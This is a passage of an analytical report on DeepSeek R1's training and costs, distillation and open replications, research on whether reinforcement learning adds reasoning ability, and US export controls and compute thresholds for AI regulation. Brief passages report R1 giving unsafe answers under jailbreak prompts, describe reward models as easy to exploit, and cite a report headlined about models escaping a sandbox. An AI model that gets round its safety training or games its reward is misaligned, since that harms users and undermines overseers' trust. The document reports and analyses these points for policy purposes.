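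DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base version of V3, which had only been pre-trained, and called the result R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Its answers also became much longer. It began to check and revise its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore went back to the V3 base model and trained R1 in four stages:

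1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked solutions. R1-Zero had written them, and human annotators and V3 had made them readable.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
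4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which combined checkable problems with scores from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) gives the scores after each stage. On AIME they were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The finished R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and four points lower on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7.

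### What the published costs cover

DeepSeek calculated its costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
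| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The cost comes to $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for the R1 work. DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 only in the *Nature* version, and it made headlines as the cost of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rightly notes that it comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But Altman was talking about building a model from scratch, while DeepSeek's figure is for improving one it already had.

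Even the two figures together are far below what DeepSeek must have spent. The V3 report says its total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Because both totals are rental prices for the final runs, they also leave out salaries and the up-front cost of a cluster of 2,048 chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

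The R1 figure is also incomplete. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips that the table does not count. It also tried reinforcement learning on 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models, without meaningful improvement on AIME. It abandoned two other techniques, one that scored each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible answers the way chess programs search through moves. Another developer who reads the paper can skip these experiments, so the published figure is a better estimate of the cost of repeating the work than of DeepSeek's total spending.

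Training R1-Zero took about 4% as many chip hours as V3's pre-training. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's hours. Chips generally do fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they pre-train a model, so the share of operations may be lower than 4%.

### Distillation into smaller models

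DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune six open-weight models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The models learned to predict R1's text, including its reasoning, one token at a time, and DeepSeek ran no reinforcement learning on them.

Even the smallest scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, where GPT-4o, a leading model without reasoning training, scored 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 72.6%.

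DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation.

Distillation takes little compute because the student model doesn't have to search for good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate many attempts, most of which may fail, and it receives only one score for each. R1-Zero generated about five million attempts. A distilled model is given a complete correct solution every time and learns from each token in it.

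The fine-tuning set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on it for three passes takes roughly 2.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of V3's pre-training. This figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher and the student's base model, which are both free to download.

By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face 10.9 million times. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service reduced this to 4.3%, but because DeepSeek published R1's weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

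### The open replications

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip hours. At $3 per chip hour, the rate for Karpathy's GPT-2 runs, that is about $20.

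"s1: Simple test-time scaling" introduced a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the stop signal and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to find its own mistake. Budget forcing raised the model's score on the AIME math exam from 50.0% to 56.7%.

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B also learned from another model's reasoning. Sky-T1 used 17,000 examples from QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, and Bespoke-32B used 17,000 from R1. The scores below come from Muennighoff and colleagues, except for the row on reinforcement learning alone, which comes from *DeepSeek-R1*.

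| Model | Reasoning examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | none | none | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
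| o1-preview | unknown | unknown | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| R1 | over 800,000 | R1-Zero and earlier R1 versions | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 survey of the field, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero as a fully open replication of reinforcement learning on a base model. The SimpleRLZoo project used GRPO on Qwen and Llama models with two public sets of mathematics problems. CodeR1-Zero did the same for programming, with 12,000 problems and 832 steps. All of them started from models that Alibaba or Meta had already pre-trained.

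The $20 for s1 is the cost of one training run. It leaves out the fee for 59,000 Gemini answers, which the group needed because the choice of examples mattered. When they picked 1,000 at random, the model did much worse on AIME. The run also depended on Google letting customers see its model's reasoning. (According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, used reasoning from R1, which anyone can run without asking a company.)

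The comparison with o1-preview also makes the small models look better than they are. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so s1's 12-point lead is a difference of three or four problems. On GPQA-Diamond, which requires considerable knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology, s1 trails o1-preview by almost 14 points. The distilled Qwen model, trained on 800 times as many examples, is still 11 points behind. R1, which has a much larger base model, comes within two points. Training on a thousand worked solutions seems to teach a model to reason at length without supplying facts it never learned.

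R1's gains over V3 were uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking each attempt takes too long. It also describes reward models as easy to exploit, which makes the method hard to use where no program can check the answer. These limits suggest that the method would transfer more readily to finding software flaws, where a program can test whether an attack works, than to laboratory biology, where a test may take weeks. The replications provide no direct evidence on either.

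### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training set were correct, according to the group's own automatic grader. A model that improves this much from a thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, probably isn't learning much new mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reads the result as evidence that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights. Guo and colleagues make a similar point about R1, writing that pre-trained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning".

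Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

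On this account, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but the model can lose some of the rarer ones. Distilled models, however, solved problems that their base models could not.

A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard problems it solved in one set. They also found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

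GRPO's formula gives a reason to expect this. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that ordinary reinforcement learning therefore can't use problems that are slightly too hard for a model.

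They tried to overcome this with a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. This shows that a model can exceed the limits of its base model. But the new ability seems to have come partly from the teacher, so the result also supports Yue and colleagues' view of distillation.

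Without a teacher model, the results of training depend on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning clearly extended the range of Zebra puzzles that models could solve. These logic puzzles are probably rarer in pre-training text than mathematics. On AIME, the base model again caught up with the trained one. The paper also reports that pass@k changes with the sampling settings, so it is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

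The length of training also matters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a short run of reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion parameters mostly strengthened features that control formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. Strengthening those features by hand in the model before reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the short run had achieved. But when the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

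Taken together, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion for short training on familiar mathematics, which is what most of the cheap replications did. It does not show a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve in general, because CodeR1-Zero trained for only 832 steps. That is fewer than a tenth as many as R1-Zero, which is itself an early and small example by the standards of the leading companies.

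The dispute has limited importance for someone trying to contain a capability. If a base model can solve a problem once in 256 attempts, anyone who can check the answers automatically can get the solution by running it 256 times. Reinforcement learning saves them most of that compute. It makes a bigger difference to a user who can't tell which attempt is right.

### Which cost fell

Adding reasoning to an existing model became very cheap. It cost DeepSeek $294,000 in chip time without a stronger reasoning model to copy. The s1 group, which had one to copy, did it for about $20. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which Epoch thinks was probably o1's base model. With that training, the score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 48% to 77%.

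The compute needed to build the base model fell much less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million chip-hours on faster chips. V3 took 2.788 million, about one-eleventh as many. DeepSeek still needed 2,048 advanced chips for nearly two months, engineers who could keep them working together, and whatever research it had done beforehand. A developer without a base model would need most of these resources before it could use the low-compute method for training reasoning. DeepSeek's failures with its 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models also suggest that a weak base model is not always good enough.

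Developers who run the reasoning stage themselves may need more compute for it in future. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning soon to account for most of the training compute of leading models. R1's 5% is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it would take to reproduce a more recent reasoning model by the same method.

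Distillation avoids much of that growing cost. If a company keeps both its model's weights and its model's reasoning secret, a follower has to rely on a weaker open teacher or pay for its own reinforcement learning. The follower can still start from the best published base model, so each new open-weight release reduces the protection that secrecy gives the company.

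## Export controls on computers and chips

A developer who has no base model to copy must train one, which takes thousands of advanced chips. Governments can restrict chips more easily than methods, which spread through papers and code. The United States limited exports of fast computers for decades, and since October 2022 it has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. It raised the speed limit for exported computers nearly a thousandfold in eleven years because ordinary computers kept catching up with it.

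### The supercomputer ceilings

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of nearly all computers to communist countries. That became impossible once manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department let exporters ship machines like the IBM PC-XT freely. Supercomputers were easier to control because only a few existed, each cost tens of millions of dollars, and almost all came from American or Japanese companies. The US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to restrict them jointly, and for the first seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines.

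In 1991 officials replaced the list with a numerical rating, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They calculated a computer's rating from its hardware alone, mainly from how many operations of each type it could do per second and the length of the numbers it processed. The rating therefore measured peak speed. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), notes that the rating does not give a machine's actual performance on a particular task.

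*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the later ceilings. From 1996 the ceiling depended on the destination. The figures below are for "tier 3", the group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Ceiling in MTOPS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | First ceiling in the new unit, agreed with Japan |
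| February 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations were passing the old ceiling |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | Government review of what it could still control |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Rapid technical change in the industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left and wanted to end the controls |
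| March 2002 | 190,000 | Expected arrival of servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips |

On average, the ceiling doubled about every 13 months. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1991 ceiling. The Cray supercomputer that engineers used to design the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, was rated at 958 MTOPS, which was below the 1994 ceiling.

At first the increases came late, and the rules treated companies that made ordinary workstations as supercomputer manufacturers. In 1993 an employee of one such company, Silicon Graphics, challenged Clinton about this when he visited. The administration wanted a ceiling of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

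The last increase came too early. The White House told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers, which run at about 190,000 MTOPS, by early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them that May, and some of the others had no plans to. The old ceiling also placed little burden on exporters. In 2001 they applied for 16 licences for machines rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one.

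The law required the president to tell Congress what military uses a higher ceiling would allow and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the president's report barely discussed either, although computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials said that the market and the limits of enforcement had determined the ceiling. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had criticized the increase to 85,000 MTOPS on much the same grounds.

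### When a hardware control is worth keeping

In 1995 the government commissioned a study of whether the controls still made sense. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), began from three conditions that a control must meet: some important military problems require very fast computers, some country of concern has the scientists and armed forces to use the results, and exporting governments can stop that country from getting the computers. If the first or second condition fails, the control has no purpose, and if the third fails, it can't work.

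They turned these conditions into a test with two bounds. Let U be the performance of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls. It may buy this computer on the open market or build it at home, and U is the higher of the two. Let A be the lowest performance at which some important application is still useful. A ceiling T protects that application only if:

U ≤ T < A

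If a government sets the export threshold T below U, the highest performance of computers it can't control, it burdens honest exporters without stopping anyone from getting those computers. If it sets T at or above A, the performance the application needs, it allows exports of computers that can run the application. Once U reaches A, no threshold works for that application.

U is partly a matter of judgement. Goodman and colleagues considered a computer's size, the number of units made, the number of companies and dealers selling it, and whether a buyer could easily add processors later. They also allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature.

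In mid-1995 they put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research and weapons-design applications needed around 7,000 MTOPS or more. Another group, at about 10,000, included detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles. They expected U to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, a control could protect the first group for at most about two more years and the second for at most five.

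The two bounds also move towards each other. U rises as computers improve, and A falls as better algorithms and software let people solve the same problem with less computing. Goodman and colleagues described this algorithmic progress but gave no rate for it. The policy can outlast any one application if new, more demanding ones keep appearing. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year and keeping a list of protected applications, from which officials would delete each one that no longer needed controllable hardware.

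*Building on the Basics* identifies a weakness in their method, which dealt only with single machines. If manufacturers moved from powerful single computers to ordinary components that buyers could combine, the gap between controllable and uncontrollable machines might disappear. The shift happened within a few years. In a follow-up study three years later, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly hard to name an application that met all three conditions.

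By 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the ceiling for a single machine was 28,000. One Indian facility on the US list of suspected weapons developers was advertising its own cluster design. GAO called the controls ineffective and MTOPS an outdated measure.

However, clusters were an imperfect substitute for single high-performance machines. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. When GAO criticised the 2002 increase, the State Department answered that clusters had already made control impossible. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

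Exporters and buyers also evaded the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers even though the US government had refused several sales for nuclear-related purposes. American officials were supposed to check how Chinese buyers used their computers, but China decided when the officials could visit, and in early 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the United States adopted in 2006. The new measure is a weighted count, in trillions per second, of additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. Critics said the change merely replaced one measure of speed with another. The measure was also poor for AI, because developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the chip controls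 that followed needed a different unit.

### What the chip controls do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips in October 2022. BIS (2023) described the controls as critical for limiting weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and described US technological leadership as a requirement of national security. Limiting dangerous uses and keeping a lead are different aims. Surveillance or weapons design might need only a fixed level of AI capability, which other countries will reach eventually. A lead is relative, so the United States could keep one even while other countries improve.

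Advanced AI chips pass the 1995 test more easily than workstations did. Few companies can make them, and a large training run needs thousands, so ordinary computers are no substitute. China clearly has engineers who can use them. But A, the compute needed for any given capability, falls much faster than it did for the military applications of the 1990s.

Chip controls raise the price of each operation but don't change how many operations a model needs. A Chinese developer can use older or deliberately weakened chips, buy Chinese ones, rent chips abroad or pay smugglers. These options may cost more per operation or take longer. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress continues to reduce the number of operations Chinese developers need, because they can read the same papers and download the same open-weight models as everyone else, and they also make improvements of their own.

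Export controls can still matter after a developer has trained a model, because serving millions of users or running many AI agents also takes chips, particularly with reasoning models. A country might therefore match another country's AI capability but be unable to use it on the same scale.

### A projection for 2027 and the gap in 2026

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, projects that by 2027 a developer limited to older, export-compliant chips could pay about ten times as much for the same training run as a developer without that limit. It still expects developers under the limit to match leading models after a delay of only two to three years.

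The penalty grows because chips keep improving for everyone else. At the two rates of hardware progress given earlier, it would reach about four- to sixfold after five years. A tenfold penalty in that time would require either faster progress or permitted chips that were behind from the start.

If the compute needed for a capability falls r-fold each year, a developer facing a P-fold cost penalty must wait ln(P)/ln(r) years for the cost to fall to what its rival paid. Scharre assumed that this compute requirement halves every eight to nine months, so r is about 2.5 to 2.8. A tenfold penalty then causes a delay of 2.2 to 2.5 years, in line with the projection.

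That was a reasonable rate to use in 2024, but later estimates of catch-up progress are higher. The central estimate for recent models is that the compute requirement falls 10-fold a year, and at that rate the same penalty causes a delay of only one year. The delay would be seven months at 50-fold a year and more than three years at 2-fold.

The gap in 2026 was shorter than most of these figures. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best public closed models, though Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If the compute requirement falls 10-fold a year, a three-month delay is equivalent to a compute disadvantage of only about 1.8-fold.

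This doesn't refute Scharre's projection, because he assumed that the controls would be "maximally effective" and would stay at the technology threshold of early 2024, and neither assumption held. He also assumed that better methods would remain widely available. His projection left out at least four things that have helped Chinese developers.

A ban on new sales does not remove chips that a company has already stockpiled. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the connections between chips, and sold it legally to Chinese customers until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Stockpiled chips become less useful as newer ones improve, so the advantage of having a stockpile should shrink.

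Smuggling also adds to the supply, but nobody outside the trade knows by how much. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reported that House Democrats were seeking records about a Singapore investigation into the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. Lawmakers were asking whether American officials had mishandled the case.

Renting chips in another country is simpler, because the hardware never has to enter China. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access through cloud services "a path of least resistance" for buyers who could not import the chips. For most of the period that the 2026 gap reflects, a Chinese company could train a model in a foreign data centre on chips it could not have bought for use at home.

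Distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Chip controls do little to stop anyone from distilling an American model, because the model's outputs are text and the final training run is small.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

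People with knowledge of the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. According to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's view is convenient for Washington, since it implies that the chip controls worked until developers found a way around them. But DeepSeek has published several new methods, which a developer that only imitated other models would have trouble producing.

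The measurement is also uncertain. It compares only public models, so it leaves out any stronger ones that American companies have not released. Distilled models can also do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. The three-month figure is still good evidence that the controls, as enforced, have not kept China years behind on published benchmarks. It can't show where China would stand under stricter controls or with none.

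### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 had already started this argument. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. The United States had restricted chip exports to hold back Chinese AI, but DeepSeek had built a model close to the best American ones on chips designed to comply with the restrictions. Some added that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, in which case the controls had helped create a stronger competitor.

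Anthropic's Dario Amodei reached the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that V3 was roughly what the normal fall in costs would predict. He estimated that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money, though not nearly as little as people were claiming. To him, the only surprise was that a Chinese company had shown the expected fall.

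Amodei then argued that cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because AI companies respond to more efficient methods by spending as much as before, or more, on a better model. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems. If it could not, the United States and its allies might have them alone, at least for a time, and could use that lead to gain a longer one.

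He also thought DeepSeek's hardware showed gaps in the rules but did not show that they were useless. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800. He believed that the government had not banned some of them, that others had shipped before a ban, and that some were probably smuggled.

Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that. It resembles the earlier distinction between the access effect and the performance effect. Those who say the controls failed are talking about access, since China obtained a capability that the United States already had, and cheaper training made that easier. Amodei is talking about who gains most in performance when everyone can do more with each chip. Scale-dependent improvements strengthen this part of his case, because the developer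 with more chips benefits more from the same method.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what the controls are for. Export controls are a weak way to deny China a fixed capability, such as a model good enough for surveillance, because the compute requirement will fall until China can meet it. They could work better for preserving a lead, but only if the leader keeps its advantage in chips and followers can't copy its models.

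The evidence since January 2025 doesn't fully support either side. Chinese companies still go to great lengths to obtain American chips, which suggests that the shortage hampers them and weakens the claim that the controls failed. Amodei's reading is weakened by the size of the gap, because a lead of a few months gives the United States little time to use it as he hoped. He can reply that Washington never enforced the controls as he recommended, and the changes of 2026 partly support that reply.

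### The rules at the end of 2026

In 2024 CNAS argued that compute controls would work better alongside controls on trained models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions on licences for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Previously the government had presumed it would refuse these licences. An exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and it may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United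 States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

Governments had raised the supercomputer ceilings because they could no longer control the machines below them. BIS justified the H200 change by saying it would preserve the benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not claim that the chip could no longer be controlled.

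*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China was also restricting imports while it tried to become independent of foreign chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, nearly fifty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

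On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter. It left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The halt raised doubts about whether the licensing arrangement between the two governments would survive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

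The government was meanwhile tightening the rules on chips outside China. In May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A new rule on remote access followed on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

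Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, explains the main provisions. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

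"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a data centre, and across data centres that work as a single system, so an operator can't escape the rule by linking many smaller machines. This avoids one mistake of the MTOPS era.

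But the limit is still a fixed amount of hardware. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so a data centre could provide about 760 of them to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed, so it would take about five months on 760 H200s. If the compute requirement falls 10-fold in a year, a company could train an equally capable model on those chips in about two weeks. BIS would have to lower this limit every year to keep the same capability out of reach, whereas its predecessors repeatedly had to raise theirs.

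## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

American laws on AI safety have the same weakness as the limit on data centres, because they also depend on a fixed number. In California, a developer's safety duties apply only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The federal government chose that number in October 2023, when it was several times more than any known model had used. By the end of 2026, most of the models Anthropic was releasing took fewer operations than that to train.

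### From an executive order to state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous, but AlphaFold still fell below it.

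Under the order, both numbers were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition, which it was then supposed to update regularly. The department had not put one into force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's legislature had borrowed the 10^26 threshold by then. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt safety protocols before training, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down.

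The two tests covered models of roughly the same size in 2024, but they would soon have diverged. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a CNAS projection that the cost of a run of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, or about 1.4-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone could explain that decline. On that projection, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 2029, and the law would not cover a model that used 2 × 10^26 because it would have cost less than $100 million. The tests may have diverged even sooner. The same article reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took just under 10^26 operations in early 2025 and cost only a few tens of millions of dollars.

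A cost test therefore works like a compute threshold that rises every year as chips get cheaper. It keeps small developers exempt, but it also exempts increasingly capable models, because $100 million buys a more capable model each year.

Critics of SB 1047 argued that, without a way to bring in other measures, the bill might catch routine development and miss smaller, more efficiently trained models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill was less rigid than some critics suggested, because it let a state agency reset the compute figures by regulation from 2027, though the dollar amounts could change only with inflation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

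Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered too few models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he said a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. That September he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues.

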